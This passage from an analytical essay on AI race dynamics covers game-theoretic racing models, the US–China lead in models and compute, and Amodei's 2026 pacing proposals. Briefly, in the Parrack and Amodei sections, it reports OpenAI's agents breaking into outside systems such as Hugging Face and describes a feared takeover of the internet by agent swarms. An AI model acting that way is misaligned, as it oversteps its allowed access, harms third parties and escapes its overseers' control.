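With *c* = 10, the one-off game in the example was a dilemma. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the right-hand side is 1.6 and the threat works easily. Once that chance, *h*, exceeds 62.5%, the threat fails. A round is roughly the time a country needs to notice what its rival is doing and respond, so an intelligence explosion or a well-hidden project can weaken the threat as much as an early arrival of AGI. Faster development may also bring better products and weapons along the way, which makes acceleration more tempting.

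Abraham and colleagues hold *h* constant but acknowledge that it may change. If it rises steadily, both countries can foresee a time when the threat will no longer work. Each then knows that the other will eventually accelerate, so the threat weakens well before then.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a more hopeful result. It models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms face no risk of disaster until the leader's capability gets ahead of safety, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. Of the two patterns, racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low. When the risk is moderate, the firms may settle into either. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium but all-out racing is not, because even a firm whose rival never slows down gains more from a short period of safety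 than it loses in market position.

The cutoffs between these ranges depend on three rates. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at rate *β*, and safety advances at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. The lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and the upper one is (1 − *g*)*α*. Faster safety research lowers both, which makes pacing easier to sustain. In one example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the risk of racing is 0.9, which lies between them, so either pattern is possible. A firm slightly ahead can slow down and let its rival catch up, and if the rival then slows too, both stay safe. If the rival always races, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing immediately is worth 0.3448, so a profit-maximising firm would race even though the difference is tiny.

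Secrecy does harm in this model. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between when a firm builds an AI model and when its rival can see it. For moderate risks, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough, because with a longer lag a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals' capabilities raised the danger, but the teams in their model choose only once and cannot react to what they learn. Information can help when players can respond to it, which is why verification comes up in almost every proposal for an agreement.

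### The "suicide region"

Greater danger promotes restraint in the RAND model and in Fudenberg and Koh's. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached the opposite conclusion. Two players have to decide when to deploy AGI. It costs *I* to deploy, works with probability *π*, and is worth *V* to the first player if it works. If it fails, each player loses *D*. In the winner-takes-all version the follower gets nothing from a success, so the expected payoffs are:

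- for the player who deploys first, *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*;
- for the player who waits, −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The disaster harms both players equally, so it cancels out when a player compares its options. Deploying first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however bad the disaster would be. But deployment is worth its risks only if *πV* is greater than *I* + (1 − *π*)*D*. Tan calls the range where only the first condition holds the "suicide region".

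For example, let *I* = 10, *π* = 0.5 and *D* = 100. Players prefer to deploy first once *V* passes 20, although deployment has a positive expected value only once *V* passes 120. At *V* = 60, the first to deploy expects to lose 30 and the one who waits expects to lose 50, so each rushes to deploy despite expecting a loss. If *D* rises to 1,000, players still deploy at 20, but the break-even point rises to 1,020. Investors facing a risky and irreversible decision can usually gain by waiting, because they learn more and avoid mistakes, but here waiting only lets the rival make the mistake first.

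In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modeled competing firms and found that once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

The problem gets worse if each player thinks it is the more careful one. Tan adds a "saviour premium" equal to *D* times the difference between the player's own chance of success and its rival's. If a player puts its own chance at 50% and its rival's at 40%, the premium in the example is 10. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player would rather deploy an AGI worth nothing than let the rival go first. Both players can reason this way, though at most one can be right. Sharing the prize would remove the region, but the follower in the example would need about 45% of the prize.

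The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion assumes that the rival will deploy. If neither player deploys, neither loses anything, which is better than an expected loss of 30. Tan deliberately leaves this outcome out of the comparison, and says that the model describes a race already under way, whereas the RAND model describes the choice of whether to begin one. The two models give the same result when the rival is certain to race. In the RAND model, too, *c* is already lost once the rival accelerates, and the best response is to accelerate as well.

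The cancellation also requires that waiting does not improve safety. Suppose the rival is not quite ready, and further research will raise the chance of success from 50% to 60% by the time the rival deploys. With *D* at 1,000 and *V* at 60, a player who deploys now expects to lose 480, and one who waits expects to lose 400. Waiting is now better because the disaster is so large. Tan accepts something close to this, since a leader who is sure that its rival cannot deploy for a long time can go back to weighing ordinary costs and benefits. So the suicide region is a good description of the last stretch of a tied race between players who have given up on agreement, but a poor reason to give up on agreement years earlier.

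### How much depends on the assumptions

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards. If one instead estimates *c* at 9 and the other at 30, the more optimistic country accelerates regardless of what the other does. The more worried country then accelerates too, because staying cautious would leave it worse off. Persuading one government that AGI is dangerous may therefore change nothing until the other agrees.

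Real people may not make these calculations. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a game in which an unsafe move advanced a player by 1.5 steps and a safe one by 1 step. Unsafe moves brought a larger immediate payoff but added to the risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers expected more caution at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. In later, exploratory analyses, people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had, and tended to play unsafe more when they were behind. Only the player who took the risk suffered the setback, so the experiment cannot show how people treat a shared catastrophe, and the players were not governments. Still, the results suggest that a rival's last move may influence people more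 than the size of the danger does.

The RAND model also assumes that both countries lose *c* if either accelerates, even if the cautious one gets AGI first. That makes sense if the danger is war, but not if it is a badly built AGI, which would never be built if the cautious country won. Suppose instead that the countries lose *c* only when an accelerating country wins. With the same *A*, *B* and *x*, a country then gains by accelerating against a cautious rival only if *c* is below about 23. If *c* is above about 53, it does better to stay cautious even when its rival accelerates, whereas in the RAND model it always does better to accelerate too.

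Slowing down can also add risk. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the hazard of training a stronger model from the hazard of keeping a dangerous one in use. A slower developer stays longer at each level of capability, so it faces the second hazard for longer. Delay helps only if people learn enough about safety in the meantime. In Gan's model, if they learn nothing, neither racing labs nor labs bound by a common rule would slow down.

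In Gan's main scenario with safety research included, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes top human experts in every field. A rule that set one pace for all three, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, would stretch this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. The 75% is an assumption from another group's scenario, so the size of the drop is only illustrative. The labs race because each bears only part of the hazard its speed creates but keeps the whole advantage of arriving earlier. They also use some of any improvement in safety research to go faster. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% at their original speed, but it falls only to 66% because they speed up.

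The risk also rises with the number of labs. In Gan's model, it is 53% with two labs and 81% with four. Only the incentives change, because the total hazard when all labs move at the same speed doesn't depend on how many there are. Armstrong and colleagues also usually find that more labs mean more risk, although Gan's labs can use their full computing power however many there are.

The prize need not go to one winner either. Scott Alexander gives the examples of cars and computers, which also enriched countries that adopted them late. The closer the second country's payoff, *B*, is to the winner's, *A*, the weaker the incentive to race. If the second country in the RAND example got 80 instead of 20, the threshold would fall from 16 to 4. In Gan's model, arriving early makes a lab more likely to get the prize but does not guarantee it. Halving the influence of arrival time on who gets the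 prize lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

In the RAND and Tan models, the rivals are equal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one country to be ahead. Each country either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses for maximum safety, which slows it down somewhat. The harm from a catastrophe is set as a multiple of the value of a safe win. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all race, first between evenly matched countries and then with a leader whose advantage is slightly larger than what a country gains by racing.

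| | Lower costs | Middling costs | Higher costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level countries | Below 1.6, both race | From 1.6 to 8.9, both race or both pause, depending on trust | Above 8.9, both pause |
| One country clearly ahead | Below 1.4, both race | From 1.4 to 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races | Above 3.6, both pause |

A country has the strongest reason to race when its rival is almost level with it, and a much weaker one when it leads by months. If it pauses while an equal rival races, it has only an 18% chance of winning, so it needs either trust in its rival or a great fear of catastrophe to pause. A clear leader that pauses while its rival races still wins 62% of the time. The follower has the most to gain from cutting corners. Even so, when one country is clearly ahead, the prospect of a much less severe catastrophe is enough to make both pause than when they are level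 and cannot trust each other.

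## How large the American lead over China is and what a delay would cost

In the game models, a country with a clear lead can be more cautious than one whose rival is level with it. Amodei's 2026 plan also depends on the size of the lead, since he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead. But a country can be far ahead in one part of the AI race and barely ahead, or even behind, in another. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, divides the race into compute, models and applications.

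### Months between comparable models

The American lead in models is usually measured by counting the months between the release of a Chinese model and that of the first American model to do about as well. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

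Other estimates are lower. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two Chinese models did about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Through most of 2025 that gap was six to ten months. Epoch AI also found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones on average. (Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but this is not quite a comparison of the two countries.)

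These estimates are rougher than they look. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out on 1 December 2025 and scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o4-mini had scored 144.9 in mid-April, which makes the gap seven and a half months. But Epoch AI's range for the DeepSeek score runs from 141.0 to 147.2. At the bottom of that range, the model would be about level with OpenAI's o3-mini, from the end of January, and at the top with Grok 4, from July. The gap could therefore be five to ten months, even before allowing for errors in the American scores. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* discusses another problem, which is that companies release models only every few weeks or months, so an analyst has to choose whether to compare the Chinese model with the next American model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth curve through the American scores.

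The American lead looks smaller as a percentage difference in scores than it does in months, because a small difference can take a long time to close. Caixin Global (2026) reported from Stanford University's AI Index that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. DeepSeek-V3.2 was 6% below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released two weeks earlier, but it was more than seven months behind by the usual measure.

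Announcements of parity also tend to come too early. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year, but China did not. According to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and claimed that it was comparable to the best American models, such as Claude Fable. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found it significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. A reasonable estimate of the American lead in released models is four to eight months. Nobody outside the companies can say how large the gap is between their unreleased models.

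### Shares of the world's compute

The American lead in compute is much larger. Avi Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, puts it at about nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's figure is ten to one. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cited an older estimate from Epoch AI that the United States had about 70% of the world's AI compute and China about 15%, a ratio of nearly five to one.

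Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's value in this unit is its peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, though peak speed is not all that matters. Huawei's Ascend 910C is worth about 0.76 H100s, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 are each worth about 2.5.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, applied this measure to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to estimate how much heat the cooling equipment could remove, and from that how much power the computers could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips probably filled the buildings. They estimated that Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's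 data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, with the interval running from roughly 3% to 12%.

Horinger is a fair example of China's best data centres, although comparing it with Colossus 2 can't show the whole gap between the two countries. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

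China's main shortage is of chips, and it is in a much better position on electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that China's huge expansion of power generation could help it catch up. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, though it notes that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. But these figures cover data centres of all kinds, and power capacity is no use for AI research without chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. If other suppliers don't make up the difference, the gap in compute may well widen.

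### Use in the economy and the armed forces

A country could also lead by using AI more widely or better. This lead is the hardest to measure, and the evidence is mixed. According to Everlyn and colleagues, ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users. Caixin Global reports that the United States produced 50 of the leading models to China's 30 and had far more private investment, while China led in robots and research publications. These figures don't measure how much work AI does in either economy. Armed forces keep much of their use of AI secret, so outsiders know even less about which military is ahead.

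### What a year at half speed would cost

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the United States has an eight-month lead and that both countries normally progress at the same pace. American developers then work at half speed for a year. They make six months' worth of progress while China makes twelve, so they lose six months and have a lead of two. In general, a leader that works at a fraction *s* of its normal speed for *T* months loses

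(1 − *s*) × *T*

months of its lead, if the rival keeps its pace. At half speed, an eight-month lead would last 16 months.

The rival may not be able to keep its pace, however. Some of its progress may come from copying the leader, and this part slows down when the leader does. If the copied share is *k*, the loss falls to

(1 − *k*) × (1 − *s*) × *T*.

For the same year at half speed, this gives:

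| Share of China's progress that comes from copying | Progress China makes | Lead lost | Lead left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months' worth | 6 months | 2 months |
| A quarter | 10.5 months' worth | 4.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Half | 9 months' worth | 3 months | 5 months |
| Three quarters | 7.5 months' worth | 1.5 months | 6.5 months |

Copying by a rival reduces the lead gained from a sprint, just as it reduces the lead lost to a delay. If the United States worked 50% faster for a year, it would gain six months on a rival that copied nothing, but only three months on a rival that owed half its progress to copying.

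The table probably shows the relief coming too soon. A follower eight months behind can still learn from eight months of the leader's existing work, so China could keep up its pace for a while after American developers slowed down.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that a 15% cap, which would move companies' compute away from capabilities research, could delay an intelligence explosion by about a year if the cap began in January 2027. That is longer than the American lead in models, so China would end up four months ahead if it copied nothing. If half of China's progress came from copying, the United States would keep a two-month lead.

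So the size of the copied share matters a lot, and nobody has measured it well. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, argue that the important question is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They distinguish the capabilities China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it gets from the United States. *America First* cites a rough estimate of these contributions by the researcher Gavin Leech, but notes uncertainty about how confident Leech is in it. It also calls it very plausible that slowing American AI would slow open models elsewhere. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect China to slow down too, because its companies would have weaker models to learn from and less worth stealing.

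### Copied models, stolen weights and rented chips

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company can ask a rival's model many questions and train its own to give similar answers, which is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers itself. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) calls this freeriding. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because it may contribute a lot to Chinese models and is relatively easy to fix.

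In 2026 the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder wrote that the poor cyber results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 lent the accusation some support. They are weak evidence at most, because although a distilled model might be weak in areas where the original refuses to answer, Kimi K3 might also be weak at cyber tasks because Moonshot had less compute or didn't focus on them.

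Stealing a model's weights would be worse. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. If China copied the best American model, it would immediately erase an eight-month lead in models. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it this way, and he cites a 2024 RAND report to argue that American labs are not on track to protect themselves against a hostile state. But the theft would not give China the data centres to run the model, so the US would keep its lead in compute.

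Chinese companies can also get around that shortage by renting chips abroad. American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* found no caps on remote access through cloud companies, even to Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. No one outside those companies knew how much compute Chinese customers used. If the United States had nine times as much compute as China, and Chinese companies rented 5% of the American total, the ratio of compute in use would fall to about 5.9 to one.

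Limits on remote access would close this loophole. They would also slow down any Chinese lab that depends on rented chips, and American developers could then slow down by as much without losing ground to that lab.

Such limits would be hard to enforce while the American government can't see who uses the chips. ChinaTalk argues that the government needs something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme, in which cloud companies check who their users are, to enforce its existing policies and learn how companies evade them.

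### Parrack's case that the United States can afford to slow down

Parrack assumes that slowing down would be safer and asks whether it would harm American security. He defines slowing down as continuing to deploy AI but running AI research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the compute that labs spend on it. His argument has four steps.

1. **A steadier pace may cost little speed.** Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already cost OpenAI weeks to months. Its agents broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity. If a slower pace avoided such setbacks, it might be about as fast overall.
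2. **Slowing down gives labs time to improve their security.** A lead that China can steal is not worth much, so some of it may be worth spending on protecting the rest.
3. **Compute buys research speed.** As AI systems become more useful in research, a lab with more chips can employ more AI researchers and run more experiments at once.
4. **Compute also buys workers.** Even if Chinese models were just as good, the United States could run about nine times as many of them in its economy and its armed forces.

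The first step is the weakest. A slower pace might not have prevented OpenAI's setbacks, and in the example above, a year at half speed loses six months of progress, far more than the few weeks of trouble it might avoid. The second step is stronger, because improving security takes time and protects whatever lead remains, but it works only if labs use the time for security.

The third step matters most. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. That doesn't make its research 3.5 times as fast, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He estimates that it makes research about 1.9 times as fast, given equally capable AI. This is close to a square-root rule, since √3.5 is about 1.87. The American lab could match its rival's speed with 29% of its compute and use the other 71% for safety, security and customers.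 With 57%, it would have twice its rival's research compute and, under the square-root rule, go about 1.4 times as fast.

This changes the result of the delay example. If American research normally went 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research, then at half speed it would still go 0.95 times as fast, and a year at that speed would shorten the American lead by less than a month.

But if American labs already had such an advantage, their lead should have grown by almost a year every year. Instead, it has stayed around seven months since 2023. Perhaps compute is only now starting to have this effect, as Parrack's argument about improving AI suggests. Perhaps catching up is easier than going first, or China regains much of the advantage by copying. If copying is the explanation, slowing down would still lose little of the lead, but for a different reason. If catching up is simply easier, the United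 States would need much of its extra speed just to keep its current lead, and Parrack's estimate is too hopeful.

The fourth step depends less on research. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left and China 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. Parrack writes that this is enough for several AI defenders against each AI attacker. Numbers may matter less in cybersecurity, because defenders have to cover every weakness and an attacker needs only one. Nine times as many AI workers would be a great advantage in most other work if the models were about equally good.

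### Three objections

Parrack considers three ways the advantage could fail. In the first, China pools its compute and the United States does not. The nine-to-one ratio is between countries, but labs do the research, and a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one. If that Chinese lab has a fifth of its country's compute, pooling would give it five times as much, or about 40% more than the American lab.

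Parrack replies that the United States has so much compute that it could match half of China's with less than 6% of its own. One very large lab, or a few working together, could therefore probably keep up, though it would be harder for each lab separately. A government that pools chips can spread thousands of small experiments over many data centres, but a single large training run works best with the chips in one place. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics chips and cites forecasts that the number could reach the millions by 2030. China has no site close to that size.

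The second objection is that export controls might fail while the United States is going slowly. The effect would depend on what gets through. Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, so smuggled memory would help it. But Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as its entire domestic supply for 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. By then Nvidia should get about nine times as much compute from each gigabyte of memory.

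Sales of finished chips would weaken Parrack's argument more. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, warned that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so three million would equal 37 sites like Horinger. The American government can prevent such sales, so this is mostly an objection to slowing down and loosening the controls at the same time. Anthropic, which has an interest in the question because it competes with Chinese labs, describes one scenario for 2028 in which the United States closes the loopholes and stays ahead, and another in which it leaves them open and Chinese companies catch up.

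The third objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. This is quite possible, because the lead is about eight months, measurements of it can be wrong by two or three months either way, and China might have a better model than it has released. Parrack's answer again depends on compute, because a country with spare chips can move them back into research. At 1.9 times China's speed, the United States could make up two months in a little over two months. But this is true only if both countries have equally capable AI. If China pulled ahead during an intelligence explosion, its better models might speed up its research enough to cancel the American advantage in chips. Spare chips are most useful if the United States notices early that it is losing its lead, so any plan to slow down would have to include regular testing of Chinese models.

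Parrack makes a good case that the United States could slow down moderately and still stay ahead of China, as long as export controls hold and labs protect their model weights. His case for a long slowdown is much weaker, because his estimate of research speed is uncertain and the American lead in models is short.

### Whether a lead in models is a lead in power

Some critics think all these estimates measure the wrong thing. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues, but asks what it means to lead. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Even with a better model, producing drones still takes minerals, parts, factories and trained engineers, and the drones then have to reach the battlefield. Bauschard would rather ask about particular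 capabilities, such as whether one country can carry out cyberattacks that the other cannot detect or counter, and whether that advantage would outlast the next model release.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* goes further and argues that models are becoming commodities. In 2025 the most popular model in Cursor, a programming tool, changed nearly every month. Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year were within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. If good models are cheap and widely available, the advantage should go to the country that uses them best. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also criticises the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins, and the chip controls based partly on that belief.

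These critics are right about most of what AI does today. A few months' lead on general tests has not given the United States power over China, and China's strength in manufacturing would make a small lead in models matter even less in a long war. Parrack's argument is partly consistent with theirs, since it is based on how much AI each country can put to work. Compute can't replace factories or trained soldiers, but it affects how widely a country can use AI, so the nine-to-one compute lead he describes is more relevant to their concerns than a lead of eight months.

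The commodity argument is less convincing for more powerful systems. A cheap model that is a few months old is a good substitute when the newest one is only slightly better at programming, but it would be a poor substitute if the newest one could break into systems that the older one could not defend. CAISI's and AISI's results for Kimi K3 suggest that gaps between models can already be larger in cybersecurity than general scores imply.

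## The 2026 proposals to slow down, alone or with China

In 2024 Dario Amodei wanted democracies to gain a clear lead in AI. In September 2026 he still wanted them to lead, but he now thought the whole industry, including Anthropic, which he runs, had to slow down. He calls this "pacing" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would keep training new models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

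### Why Amodei wants more time

He changed his mind for two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and he feared they would improve faster than people's ability to understand and control them. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also alarmed him. He thought that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable but no better aligned agents might use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

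Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because researchers would have had no good use for the time. That year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent the time on alignment. The public would also have longer to decide how it wants to use AI.

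On this view, extra time is most valuable while models are capable enough for researchers to learn from but still too weak to do irreparable damage. That is a good reason to slow down now instead of earlier or later, but whether a year or two is enough depends on how hard alignment turns out to be.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators, from groups such as the nonprofit METR, check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the alignment of its finished models and of the way it trains them. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
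2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take seriously the problem of verifying them.

The evaluators matter to the rest of the plan because they would check any promise about pace. Competitors that agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law, and Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination among companies are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

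### Reactions in Washington and Beijing

Sam Altman agreed the same day. In a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he wrote that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks and that the company would admit embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops frontier AI, publicly agreed as well. In an Associated Press-NORC poll from early October, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was too slow (quoted in josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*).

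The Trump administration and its allies were much less keen. Trump blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning about "things that won't happen", as Superville and Tang reported. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would cost the United States its edge over China. He also rejected a transnational agency and said that companies were free to slow down by themselves (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, likewise told Amodei and the other executives that they set the pace of development and could agree not to build superintelligence if they did not want it.

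Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also put the responsibility on the companies and refused to let the government become their "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He wanted to stay ahead of China, but took a softer position than Johnson. By early October he was criticising AI "alarmism" while conceding that more cooperation with China was desirable (International Business Times, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*).

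Johnson attacked a moratorium, but Amodei had proposed pacing, which stops short of one. The suggestion that companies should simply slow down is partly right, because Anthropic could do more alone than it had done by September, and it soon did. But as Gan's model suggests, a company that wants to slow down a lot needs an agreement that binds its competitors. Only the government can make such an agreement safe under antitrust law, so Johnson and Sacks were telling the companies to do alone what they most needed the government's help to do.

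Other critics doubted Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A leading company has an interest in rules that preserve the current ranking.

Chinese commentators applied the same suspicion to the United States as a whole. Qi (2026) collected several of their reactions in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert, thought American companies were nervous because Chinese models were improving rapidly, and so wanted everyone else to slow down "while they keep running". Others thought Amodei and Johnson were both speaking for a single policy of containing China. There is some basis for this in the essay, which proposes tighter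 chip controls and a crackdown on distillation as well as global coordination. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" without accepting or ruling out a mutual slowdown.

Bauschard points to a contradiction in Amodei's essay, which warns both that AI may escape human control and that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. Amodei could answer that these are separate dangers and a sensible plan has to reduce both. But the more weight he puts on loss of control, the less a lead over China is worth in his own argument.

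### The November essay and Anthropic's own delays

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, moved from a general plan to an outline for American legislation, based on five principles:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies assess the alignment, monitoring and security of each new frontier model when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally. They also disclose serious incidents.
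- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations that they license, test frontier models.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to grant the access that Anthropic has granted voluntarily.
- **A speed limit.** A company waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.
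- **Pacing.** The government blocks models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", in the words that Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Dario Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. He also supports three bills aimed at China's access to chips.

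The speed limit is the newest of these ideas. Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, that successor builds another, and so on, without human intervention or understanding. AI cannot do this yet, but he thinks it may be able to soon. A waiting period between successors would limit how many a company could build in a year, however fast its models worked. The maximum would be 26 with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait, and four with a 90-day wait.

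Until progress is that fast, the wait has a milder effect, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research *r* times as fast as the old one does. A wait of *W* days then costs the company

*W* × (1 − 1/*r*)

days of progress. If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, a 14-day wait costs less than five days and a 90-day wait costs 30. The cost rises as models become more useful for research, which is also when Amodei most wants to slow them down.

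Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei wrote that the company might lengthen it over time. He recommends 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) took the gap as a sign of the commercial pressure on AI companies. Anthropic had sold its first public shares less than two weeks before.

The company also delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company's safety work is not good enough by then. It was mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted it. Staff who moved to security and monitoring found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's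 internal systems. The company had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He puts their lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months most of the time (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Ma was therefore wrong to expect that no company would slow down at all, but right that none would stop, because Anthropic continued its research while the training run waited.

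Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, welcomes the measures but objects to the strategy behind them. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a company that shows responsible practices are possible attracts staff and customers, and its rivals then copy the practices. He says this works best for a company in the lead, and admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to set a good example, and he considers the example woefully inadequate. He also argues that a company in second place could set the same example with less harm. In a footnote, Amodei accepts that the method works for a company that is behind, but says it works less well.

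### How much time the measures would buy

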